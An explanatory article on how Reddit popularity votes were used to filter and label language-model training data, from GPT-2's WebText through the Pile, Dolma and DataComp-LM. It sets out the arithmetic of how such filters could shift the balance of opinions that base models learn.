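# How filtering pretraining data by popularity votes shapes the values of language models

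## What vote filtering is and what it could do to a model's values

Vote filtering means keeping or dropping a language model's training text according to the votes people gave it online. Most of the votes come from Reddit, a large American discussion site where users vote each other's contributions up or down. In the first well-known case, in 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to assemble WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2. Developers wanted an easy way to tell that someone had found a text worth reading. But people also vote for what they agree with and what makes them laugh, and vote filtering may carry those preferences into the training text and then into the model.

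### Base models and what comes after

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. *Language Models*, a guide for non-specialists (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), describes the output as a number between 0 and 1 for every word in the model's vocabulary, with all the numbers adding up to 1. In practice, none is exactly zero. The units are actually tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. To produce text, the program picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

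The probabilities come from training, which developers do in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and clean the data, then run pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Over weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's internal settings to give a higher probability to the word that came next. Nobody has to label the text as true or sensible, because the text itself supplies the word to be predicted.

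Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen example responses, and then use preference optimisation, which makes the responses that people prefer more likely.

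### The value prior

Since a base model gives every continuation some probability, it also gives some probability to every opinion a sentence can express. For example, the sentence opening "Hunting animals for sport is" could continue with "wrong" or "fine". If a base model gave "wrong" a probability of 6% and "fine" a probability of 2% (invented numbers), "wrong" would be three times as likely as "fine". The other 92% would go to words like "a", "not" and "legal", which don't yet show whether the sentence will approve of hunting.

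Researchers express such a lean as a number in different ways. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a paper that gives language models multiple-choice questions, rescales the probabilities of the answer options so that they add up to 1. In the hunting example, that would give 75% and 25%. Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, subtract the logarithm of one probability from the logarithm of the other. For hunting, the difference is about 1.1 with natural logarithms, and zero would mean no lean. A single pair of words is weak evidence, partly because "fine" and "wrong" differ in how common they are in English, whatever the subject. Papadopoulou and colleagues average over five pairs of opposed judgements, including "ethical" and "unethical".

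A base model's value prior is its tendency, before any post-training, to give some opinions, tones and moral framings more probability than others. In statistics, a prior is the distribution one starts from before new evidence arrives. The nearest published term is "alignment prior", which *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines as a distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours (roughly, those that developers would and would not want). A base model draws from this distribution when a prompt casts it as a particular persona.

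That condition about the persona also matters for opinions. The same base model will probably produce different opinions when it continues a hunting magazine than when it continues a vegan blog. So a value prior is never a single number, and anyone who measures one has to specify the openings they used.

### Why developers filter web text

The web is far too big and messy for developers to train a model on all of it. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages scraped since 2008, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. Much of this material is of little use for training, such as duplicates, stray page code and text in languages the developer doesn't want. Some of it is toxic, and some may contain questions that developers will later use to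 test the model, which would spoil the test. Using a smaller corpus also saves computing time.

Pretraining corpora are too large for people to sort by hand, so developers need a rule that a computer can apply. Serrano and colleagues report a colleague's estimate that reading a corpus of trillions of words without a break would take thousands of years.

Albalak and colleagues split any such rule into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, such as the likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses that number to filter the documents, for instance by keeping only those that score above 0.9. The selection mechanism is easy to write, but it is hard to find a number that is related to quality. Reddit votes are one candidate, and millions of people have been producing them for free.

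### Posts, comments and vote scores

Reddit users submit posts, which can be links to other sites, text, images or videos. In the site's early days, every post was a link. Other users comment on the posts and reply to each other's comments. All of this happens inside subreddits, which are communities devoted to one topic or one kind of content. Users create and moderate the subreddits, and each has its own rules about what people may post.

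Each user can cast one vote, up or down, on each post or comment. The vote score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction for newcomers, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. It explains that an upvote means the user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it. The score doesn't distinguish between these two reasons for upvoting.

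A net score also leaves out how divided the voters were. A comment with 8 upvotes and no downvotes scores 8, and so does one with 508 upvotes and 500 downvotes, even though voters were almost evenly split on the second. The score doesn't show whether the comment came from a subreddit with a few hundred members or a few million, either.

Reddit users use "karma" to mean both the score of an individual post or comment and the running total on a user's profile. Vote filtering uses the individual score. Reddit's help page, as quoted by the technology site Android Authority, describes the total as only "an approximate reflection of your upvotes".

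### The chain from a vote to a model

Between a click on an arrow and a sentence from an assistant there are five steps:

1. People vote, and each post or comment ends up with a vote score.
2. A developer selects text with the help of those scores, using a threshold or a classifier.
3. The text that passes goes into a corpus, usually together with text from other sources.
4. A base model learns from the corpus in pretraining.
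5. Post-training modifies the base model.

A vote threshold is the lowest score at which a developer keeps a text. The score can belong to the text itself, as in the open corpus that *Dolma* (2024) describes, which leaves out comments with fewer than 3 votes. It can also belong to a post that links to a web page on another site, in which case the training text comes from the linked page.

A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble a reference set, a collection of examples the developer has chosen as good. One of the reference sets in *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of building training sets, pairs Reddit posts with their top-scoring answers. The classifier learns to tell such examples from ordinary web pages and can then score any page. Votes can therefore influence the selection of text that no Reddit user voted on.

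### Three claims

People who worry that Reddit votes shape chatbots' opinions are usually making three claims. The first is that vote filtering increases the share of some opinions or tones in the corpus. The second is that this change in the corpus changes the base model's value prior. The third is that the change in the model persists through post-training into the assistant.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Researchers can show that the corpus changes without training a model, by comparing the text before and after filtering. The cleanest way to show that the base model changes is to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare the probabilities they give to opposed completions. To show that the change persists, researchers would have to put both base models through the same post-training and measure again.

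Any of the later claims could be false even if the earlier ones are true. The filtered text may be too small a part of the corpus to change the model's values, or it may change the base model's values and post-training may then hide the change. Tice and colleagues observe that work focused on post-training treats the base model as fairly neutral material for later stages to shape, an assumption they dispute. If that assumption were right, the persistence claim would be false and the other claims would hardly matter to users.

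A marked political lean in an assistant doesn't prove that votes put it there, because post-training can also create a lean. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its responses support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They track this measure only through post-training, and leave separating the effects of post-training from those of pretraining to future work.

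### How much a filter can shift the balance

The claim about the corpus comes down to simple arithmetic. Take a pool of documents that each express either view A or view B, and leave out the documents that express neither. Let $a$ be the share that holds view A. Let $s_A$ be the pass rate of the A documents, meaning the fraction of them that gets through the filter, and $s_B$ the pass rate of the B documents. Out of $N$ documents, $a \cdot s_A \cdot N$ survive on the A side and $(1-a) \cdot s_B \cdot N$ on the B side. The total $N$ cancels, and the share of A after filtering is

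$$\frac{a \cdot s_A}{a \cdot s_A + (1-a) \cdot s_B}$$

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 documents, 500 for each view, and the filter keeps 30% of the A documents and 20% of the B documents. That leaves 150 for A and 100 for B. The split changes from 50/50 to 60/40, even though the filter removed most of the documents on both sides.

The filter's effect on the balance between the two views depends only on the ratio of their pass rates. The odds of A against B after filtering are the odds before, multiplied by $s_A/s_B$. Here that gives 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, or 60/40. Pass rates of 3% and 2% would also give 60/40, but would leave a tenth as much text. A filter that passes both views at the same rate doesn't change the balance, however strict it is.

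Developers often run several filters in a row. If a second filter favours A among the survivors by the same 3 to 2, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, or about 69% for A. The result also depends on how common A was at the start. If A began as a 10% minority, a single pass would lift it only to about 14%.

Mixing the filtered documents with more balanced text reduces the skew. Suppose the filtered documents supply a tenth of all the text on the question, and the other nine tenths are evenly split. Then a 60/40 split in the filtered part comes to 51/49 overall. The formula counts documents, but a model trains on tokens, so if the documents for one view are longer, that view gets more weight than its count suggests. A 60% share in the corpus also does not mean that the base model will give view A a probability of 60%, and finding out how the two are related takes experiments.

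A filter can shift the balance of opinion without testing for opinion. Suppose a filter selects only by length, passing 40% of long posts and 10% of short ones. If two thirds of the posts for A are long but only one third of the posts for B are, the filter passes 30% of the posts for A (two thirds of 40% plus one third of 10%) and 20% of the posts for B (one third of 40% plus two thirds of 10%). These are the same rates as in the first example, and the corpus again comes out at 60/40.

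Filtering on anything that correlates with opinion, such as spelling, humour or the subreddit where someone posted, can shift the mix of opinions in a corpus, as filtering on length does here. Serrano and colleagues caution that reasonable-looking quality filters can favour writing more typical of wealthier or more educated groups, whose opinions may well differ from other people's. So even a developer who checks every rule in a filter and finds nothing about politics or morals has to count the opinions before and after filtering to know whether the corpus now favours some of them.

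## Where vote scores enter the training data directly

### WebText and votes on links

Before GPT-2, most language models learned from a single kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or fiction. OpenAI wanted a much wider mix because it suspected that a large enough model would learn to translate or answer questions just from the examples of these tasks on ordinary web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, reports that Common Crawl has plenty of variety but serious quality problems. An earlier team had found many mostly unintelligible documents in it, and had got its best results by keeping only the pages most similar to the test its model would take. Radford, Wu and colleagues didn't want to assume which tasks their model would perform, so they looked for pages that people had already picked out for reasons not tied to any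 one task.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-2, relied on Reddit users' votes to select web pages for training. The dataset was built from every Reddit link to an outside page that had received at least 3 karma. The paper calls this a rough indicator of "whether other users found the link interesting, educational, or just funny". That description doesn't mention accuracy or fairness, and the paper doesn't explain why the threshold was 3 rather than 2 or 10.

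The threshold let through 45 million links. The team extracted the pages' text with two existing programs, left out links created after December 2017, removed duplicates and did some further cleaning. They also removed every Wikipedia page, because many of their planned tests draw on Wikipedia. This left 40 GB of text in slightly over 8 million documents, or fewer than one document for every five links. Radford and colleagues don't report how many links fell below the threshold, so readers can't tell from their figures how strict it was.

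GPT-2 is an unusually pure case of vote filtering because it was trained only on WebText, with no unfiltered text to dilute whatever skew the votes produced.

The votes, however, were for Reddit posts, while the text came from the web pages they linked to, which other people had written. Someone who upvotes a link to a newspaper article may like the article, the headline or the politician in the photograph, and may not have opened the link. The journalist may never have used Reddit. WebText also leaves out the discussion under the post, where Reddit users give their own opinions. So if WebText passed on the tastes of Reddit's voters, it did so through the links they upvoted.

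### Copies and successors of WebText

OpenAI did not release WebText or the code that produced it. According to *WebText Background*, part of the guide to a later corpus, OpenWebText2, this prompted Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen to make an open copy, OpenWebText. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2020) offer it for download in *OpenWebText*. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) lists the steps: collect links from Reddit posts, download the pages, then remove those not in English, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. That left 8,013,769 documents, nearly the same number as in WebText.

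The UCI list doesn't include a vote threshold, but OpenWebText's makers probably did apply the threshold of 3. *Dolma* names OpenWebText as a corpus that used votes, and EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* calls it a reproduction of the WebText pipeline. The original code is no longer available to check.

EleutherAI, an open research group, then built OpenWebText2, which covers Reddit posts from 2005 up to April 2020 and includes languages other than English. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) explains that many pages appear on Reddit more than once, so the group combined the scores of all posts that linked to the same address. EleutherAI dropped addresses with a combined score below 3, downloaded the rest and removed near-duplicates. The cleaned version has 17,103,059 documents and 65.86 GB of text.

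Because OpenWebText2 combines the scores of all the posts that link to an article, an article can get in by being posted repeatedly, even if no single community likes it much. Suppose three people post the same article in three subreddits, and each post ends with a score of 1. OpenWebText2 accepts the article because its combined score is 3, while a rule that applied the same threshold to each post separately would reject it. The threshold is easy to change, since 3 is the default value of a setting in *Dataset Replication*, OpenWebText2's instructions for rerunning the code.

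There is also a raw version with nearly 70 million documents. It could be valuable for testing whether the threshold favours some opinions, since that requires pages from above and below the threshold. But the two accounts of the raw version don't quite agree. Gao and colleagues write that the group dropped low-scoring addresses before it downloaded anything. The guide describes the raw version as containing "all scraped pages" and mentions the minimum score only for the cleaned one.

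OpenWebText2 became one of 22 parts of the Pile, a corpus of about 825 GiB that EleutherAI released for training large models. It makes up 7.6% of the Pile's text but 10% of its training weight, because each pass over the corpus includes it twice. The Pile also filters two other sources by popularity. It takes up to three top answers per question from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and requires at least 3 upvotes for each. It includes projects from GitHub, where programmers share code, only if they have more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Gao and colleagues say they copied the star filter from WebText. OpenWebText2, Stack Exchange and GitHub together carry about 23% of the Pile's training weight, although a threshold on code probably has little to do with moral or political opinions.

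OpenAI also kept using votes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) first described WebText2, a larger version of WebText that OpenAI made by collecting links over a longer period. WebText2 made up 19 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available for training GPT-3 in 2020, or just under 4%, but OpenAI considered it better than most of the rest and gave it 22% of the training mix. Training went through WebText2 almost three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl portion.

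How much a source skews a mixed corpus depends on its training weight. If WebText2 had a 60/40 split on some question and everything else were even, a 4% share would move the overall balance to about 50.4%, and a 22% share would move it to 52.2%. Both shifts are small, but the calculation assumes that votes didn't affect the rest of the mix, and OpenAI had filtered the Common Crawl portion with a classifier trained on curated text, including WebText.

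### Dolma and votes on comments

About 3% of Dolma's tokens come from Reddit itself. In this portion, people voted on the text the model learns from, presumably after reading at least some of it.

The team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, started from an archive of Reddit posts and comments written between December 2005 and March 2023. Because Reddit discussions branch, the team had to decide what to treat as a single document. They trained small models on three versions of the data: one with every post and comment standing alone, one with the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and one with whole threads including the opening post. The models trained on separate posts and comments did best on the team's tests, so Dolma uses that version, in which a popular rebuttal appears without the remark it rebuts.

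Several rules then thin out the text:

- Comments need at least 500 characters and posts at least 400. Posts get the lower limit because they looked better when the team read some. Nothing may exceed 40,000 characters.
- Comments need a vote score of at least 3.
- Anything that its author deleted, a moderator removed or its author labelled as "over 18" goes.
- So does everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. The team merged several existing lists and added every subreddit where more than 10% of posts carried an adult-content tag.

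After some further filters for hateful and sexual content, personal details and duplicates, 377 million documents remain, with about 89 billion tokens.

Dolma's length rule probably changes this text a good deal. The 500-character minimum, about a solid paragraph, excludes a one-line joke even if it has 5,000 upvotes. WebText's developers accepted "just funny" as a reason for a vote, and Dolma's rule excludes much of what people upvote for being funny. Dolma still relies on the votes of ordinary Reddit users, but only to select among longer pieces of writing.

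*Dolma* gives two reasons for the vote threshold, both from earlier research, and notes that WebText and OpenWebText had also used votes. Low scores are more common deep in a thread, where comments answer other comments, and on material likely to set off emotionally charged discussion. The second reason suggests that the developers wanted the filter to make the corpus calmer, though it doesn't show that a threshold of 3 does so. In a footnote about filtering in general, the paper says that "quality filter" is a poor name for tools that select text by "criteria that are inherently ideological".

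### Votes as labels

Filtering by a vote threshold discards text that scores below it. Developers can instead keep both higher-voted and lower-voted text and train a model to tell them apart, as Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

Askell and colleagues were working on preference models, which give a text a single score that is higher for texts people would prefer. Developers can use a preference model as an automatic grader when they train an assistant. They normally train the grader on pairs of responses that paid workers have compared, and these comparisons are expensive. Askell and colleagues wanted to see whether a grader would need fewer of them if it was first trained on millions of free comparisons from the web. They called this extra stage preference model pretraining.

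For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer with $u$ upvotes a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{round}(\log_2(1+u)) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer with a negative vote count scores −1. Other scores are logarithmic, so an answer needs roughly twice as many votes to go up a point. Answers with 5 to 10 upvotes score 3, and those with 11 to 21 score 4. The asker's acceptance adds one point, so an accepted answer with 7 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one with 15. Each training pair consists of two answers to the same question with different scores, and the higher-scoring one is marked as better. The dataset has 5.8 million of these pairs.

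For Reddit, they paired comment chains from the same post that differed only in the last comment, and marked the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used no logarithm or minimum gap, so a lead of one vote counted as much as a lead of a thousand. All 1.1 million pairs came from subreddits that the team thought had the best data, including `askscience`, `changemyview`, `relationship_advice` and `UpliftingNews`. The team left out `AmItheAsshole`, where users judge each other's behaviour, because one of their ethics tests drew on that subreddit.

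In training, the grader gives the better text a number $r_{\text{good}}$ and the worse text a number $r_{\text{bad}}$, and the training procedure tries to reduce

$$L = \log(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}})$$

This depends only on the gap between the grader's scores for the two texts. It is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and about 0.13 when the better text scores 2 points higher.

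Unlike a fixed threshold, comparing comments under the same post controls for topic and potential audience, so a comment isn't favored just because its subreddit has millions of members. But the grader also learns to rank comments that a threshold would treat alike. Comments with 40 and 400 upvotes both pass Dolma's filter, but here the grader learns to rate the first as worse.

The team combined the vote data with a third set, made from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism, and trained the graders on all of it. They then gave the graders small amounts of new material to learn from, such as human rankings of summaries and sets of moral judgements. With only 500 new pairs, models above roughly a billion parameters did clearly better if they had trained on the combined data first. The gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

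The grader later scored higher when the team had taught it only to call one text good and the other bad, instead of teaching it the exact order. The gain was about 5% with 500 new pairs and 2% with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a grader that has learned a detailed ranking has to unlearn part of it when the next task ranks things differently. If they are right, the order that votes produce partly hindered the grader from learning the judgements Anthropic wanted.

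Despite its name, preference model pretraining happens after ordinary pretraining, and it trains the grader. If a company uses that grader in post-training, votes can influence the assistant even if the base model was not trained on vote-filtered text. Comparing only base models would not reveal this influence.

Researchers still use votes as labels. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of stories from the subreddit `r/WritingPrompts`, where users write fiction in response to a suggested idea. A story counted as high-scoring if its score reached 10. The high-scoring stories were on average 1.30 times as long as the others. Many of the low-scoring entries were moderators' removal notices rather than stories, and one phrase from these notices appeared in 1,957 entries, all of them low-scoring. The researchers deleted the notices and matched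 the groups by length. Without those corrections, a model could have predicted popularity fairly well from length and removal notices. Askell and colleagues had a similar worry about their graders, and found that the graders did better if they also learned to imitate the winning text.

### What developers use now

Direct vote thresholds are still in use. *GASTON* (2026) describes a model of text in online communities, pretrained on Reddit posts with a score of at least 25. Its developers call the score a "community-driven signal of quality" and expect it to filter out spam and low-effort posts. But GASTON is a specialised research model, and its 6.4 million pieces of text are a tiny amount compared with the corpora used to train chatbots.

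Among the older open corpora, OpenWebText and Dolma still contain text selected by votes, and anyone can train on them. OpenWebText2 is harder to get. Hugging Face's *OpenWebText2* page marks the copy there as defunct because the source data is unavailable.

The Allen Institute for AI has since moved on to other ways of using Reddit. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on its newer family of open models, describes a dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards. The developers chose subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions supply 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens in midtraining, a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining run and uses more carefully chosen text. In a trial where the questions made up half of a 10-billion-token mix, the model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,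 than it did with web text alone.

The paper's main description of this dataset mentions no vote threshold, so the dataset shouldn't be counted as vote-filtered just because it comes from Reddit. The rewriting also replaces the users' wording with another model's. This probably loses much of their tone, though it might keep some of their assumptions about what the right answer is.

Other developers inherit such data when they reuse the whole mix. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining on three variants of the same 100-billion-token mix. The variants changed only some of the science and reasoning data, so the Reddit questions stayed in all three. One team's choice about Reddit data can therefore carry over to models from teams that never handled that data themselves.

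Much less is known about the training data of the models most people use. In 2024, *Dolma* reported that the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 disclosed little or nothing about their data, sometimes not even its size. Meta let people download Llama 2 but described its data only vaguely. OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 don't show whether it still uses a vote threshold.

Companies pay for Reddit's text. Google's licence allows it to train AI models on Reddit content. *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, an article on the investment site Insider Monkey, puts the price at roughly $60 million a year. OpenAI announced its own agreement in May 2024, which gives it access to Reddit's data interface. The Google deal may be ending. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports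 in July that Reddit would not extend it. In early August, Reddit's shares fell 21% after the company announced no new licensing deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

Google and OpenAI have not disclosed whether or how they use vote scores to choose Reddit text for training. A company with a licence to train on Reddit's text could instead use everything it receives, pick out certain subreddits or apply its own quality classifier.

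## How quality classifiers pass voters' taste on to the wider web

Reddit users have never voted on most of the web, so a vote threshold can't sort it. Developers who want more text than upvoted links provide therefore use quality classifiers, which can extend the voters' influence to pages they never voted on.

### How a classifier scores a page

To train a classifier, a developer needs two collections of text. One is the reference set, which the developer labels good. The other is usually a random sample of web pages, which the developer labels bad without checking them. Training then identifies words that are more common in one collection than in the other.

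For GPT-3, OpenAI used logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Each word has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the words on a page, adds a constant, and turns the total $z$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In an invented example, the constant is −1 and the weights are 1.5 for "reported", 1 for "because", −2 for "click" and −1.5 for "cart". A page containing only "reported" and "because" totals 1.5 and scores 0.82, while a page containing only "click" and "cart" totals −4.5 and scores 0.01. Most later filters use fastText, a program that works similarly and is fast enough to run on billions of pages. Developers often configure it to use pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words.

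A classifier like this can pick up traces of opinion because people on different sides of an argument use different words. In American debates about immigration, one side tends to write "illegal immigrants" and the other "undocumented immigrants". If the second phrase were more common in the reference set than on the web at large, the classifier would give it a positive weight, and pages that used it would score slightly higher. The opinions of Reddit's voters could therefore affect the selection of pages they never saw. The effect might be small, since a page's score also depends on hundreds of words that have nothing to do with immigration.

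### GPT-3's random draw

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, reports that OpenAI filtered 45 TB of compressed text from Common Crawl down to 570 GB, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI trained the classifier using WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as bad ones. The filtered pages made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Counting WebText2 as well, Reddit votes helped select about four fifths of the mix, although Wikipedia and the books also influenced the selection of most of that text.

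OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some that looked unlike the reference set. Instead of a fixed cut-off, it used a lottery. For each page, the computer drew a random number $X$ and kept the page if

$$X > 1 - \text{score}$$

The numbers came from a function called `numpy.random.pareto`. The documentation of NumPy, the programming library that supplies the function, explains that it draws from a Lomax distribution, which is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at 0. The shift is essential here, because a standard Pareto draw is never below 1 and the rule would have kept practically everything. For a Lomax distribution, the probability that a draw exceeds $x$ is $(1+x)^{-\alpha}$, where a higher $\alpha$ makes large draws rarer. Putting $1 - \text{score}$ in place of $x$ gives the probability of keeping a page:

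$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - \text{score})^{-\alpha}$$

OpenAI set $\alpha$ to 9. The Pile's developers later used the same rule with 3, which is much more lenient:

| Score | Kept at α = 9 | Kept at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 17% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

OpenAI chose 9 to match the distribution of scores the classifier gave to WebText. So WebText influenced both the filter's criteria and its strictness.

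With $\alpha$ at 9, a page that scores 0.9 is 2.2 times as likely to survive as one that scores 0.8. If the pages for one view typically scored 0.9 and the pages for the opposing view 0.8, an even split between them would become 69/31 after filtering. With $\alpha$ at 3, it would become 56/44.

### The Pile's filter

The classifier used to filter the Pile's Common Crawl data is the purest case of one built on votes. Gao and colleagues first used the whole Pile as the reference set, but the classifier's sensitivity was low. They switched to OpenWebText2 alone, so every good example was a page whose links Reddit users had upvoted. The filtered Common Crawl data carries 18% of the Pile's training weight. Some popularity signal helped select about 41% of the Pile by weight, counting this data, OpenWebText2, Stack Exchange and GitHub.

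The filter kept 23.9% of the pages, but just over half of those would have been kept whatever their score. A random draw above 1 lets in any page, even one with a score of zero, and at $\alpha = 3$ one draw in eight is above 1, so 12.5% of all pages got in regardless of score. Gao and colleagues calculate that $\alpha = 9$ would have kept 6.0% of the same pages. Only about 3% of those would have got in regardless of score. Two developers who use the same reference set and formula can therefore pass on very different amounts of the voters' taste if they choose different values of $\alpha$.

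### Whose writing scores well

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested what kind of writing GPT-3's filter lets through. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as examples of good text, and 240 million words of Common Crawl as examples of bad text. When tested on text held back from training, the classifier labeled 91.7% of it correctly.

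They then needed writing from people whose circumstances they knew something about, so they chose American high school newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools, and used each school's location to look up census data. The schools aren't a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

The team first ran a regression on 10,000 opinion articles to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On a scale from 0 to 100, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food, and articles about music scored 11 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Together, these features explained about a third of the variation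 in scores.

The penalty for "I" and "you" could affect models' values because people often argue about moral questions from their own experience. A student's account of being stopped by the police would be at a disadvantage against a detached report on policing. The team found a similar pattern in 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal stories.

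Next, they averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression on the 968 schools with usable data:

| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural rather than entirely urban | −6.9 points |
| 17 percentage points more adults with a degree | +1 point |
| Home values twice as high | +1 point |
| Four times as many students | +1 point |
| Public rather than private | +1.5 points |

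These effects are modest, and the whole model explains only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. But GPT-3's random filtering rule magnifies small gaps. If two articles scored 0.30 and 0.23, about the gap between an entirely urban and an entirely rural county, the rule would keep the first 0.84% of the time and the second 0.59%, making the first 1.4 times as likely to be kept. The effect on real schools would depend on the full spread of their articles' scores.

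Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher. This raw correlation doesn't show that the classifier rewards Democratic opinions, because such counties are often more urban and better educated.

Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the classifier's scores for reliable and unreliable news ($p = 0.085$), though a measure of quality in the everyday sense should favor reliable news. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets that a fact-checking site rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated as unreliable. The samples are large enough to make this result fairly informative. By the standard formula for the test they used, the shares of the two groups above any given score differ by at most about 2 percentage points. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than amateur fan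 fiction.

These results cannot be attributed to votes alone, because Wikipedia and books supplied two thirds of the good examples. Long articles about presidents, written without the word "I", are as typical of Wikipedia as of the newspapers that Reddit users link to. Training one classifier on each source and scoring the same school newspapers with all three could separate the sources' effects. A classifier like the Pile's, which has no Wikipedia or books in its reference set, would be the most informative about the effect of votes.

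### From upvoted links to upvoted answers

*DataComp-LM* changed what developers put in the reference set. The project's team fixed the model and the training procedure and varied only the data, so that any difference in test results had to come from the data. They compared four reference sets, keeping the top-scoring 10% of pages each time. On a group of 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect, the results were:

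| Reference set | Test result |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

Upvoted links came last in the comparison. Half of the best-performing set came from a different kind of vote, on posts in ELI5 (`r/ExplainLikeImFive`), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training assistants.

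The classifier was trained on 400,000 examples, half of them good examples and half random web pages. Of the good examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes and the rest from ELI5. Each ELI5 example paired a question with its top-scoring answer, or the longer answer if there was a tie. Only questions with a score of at least 0, an answer scoring at least 5, and at least three comments were included. Simpler rules and deduplication first thinned a pool of 200 billion documents, and roughly 100,000 popular answers then helped to sort what remained.

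None of the four reference sets contains ELI5 without OpenHermes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the upvoted answers contributed. The good result also doesn't mean that Reddit's voters are good judges of writing. The team found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking training data. It chose the reference set by its test results, which mostly covered knowledge, reasoning and language. It lists fairness and safety among the things the project should cover better.

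Stricter filtering helped here. Keeping the top 15% of pages lowered the result from 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7. Earlier evidence pointed the other way. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes training 1.3-billion-parameter models on text filtered at six values of $\alpha$, with OpenWebText2 as the reference set. According to Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering made the models worse at downstream tasks. Perhaps strict filtering only helps when the reference set resembles what the tests reward.

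### Voters' taste or a subreddit's habits

The DataComp-LM classifier used random web pages as its bad examples, and its training data included no unpopular ELI5 answers. It therefore learned how top-voted answers differ from pages such as shop listings and press releases. Low-voted answers in the same thread probably differ from those pages in much the same way, since they also explain something in plain words to a person who asked.

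The classifier learned almost nothing directly about how Reddit's voters chose between answers. It reflects their taste only to the extent that winning answers, as a group, use different words from ordinary ELI5 answers. WebText has the same limitation, because OpenAI's bad examples were raw web pages rather than links that had failed to reach 3 karma. By contrast, the Anthropic graders that Askell and colleagues trained learned from pairs of comments under the same post.

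A fairly inexpensive way to test how much the votes matter would be to train a second classifier on randomly chosen answers from the same ELI5 threads and compare how the two classifiers rank web pages. If the rankings are nearly the same, the filter is mostly passing on the subreddit's general habits, and the votes have little effect.

Those habits could still affect a model's values, or at least its tone. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, rather than encyclopedias or books. A filter built on them should favour explanations over arguments, expressions of grief or jokes. The test results don't show whether it also favours one side of an argument.

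### The classifier's descendants

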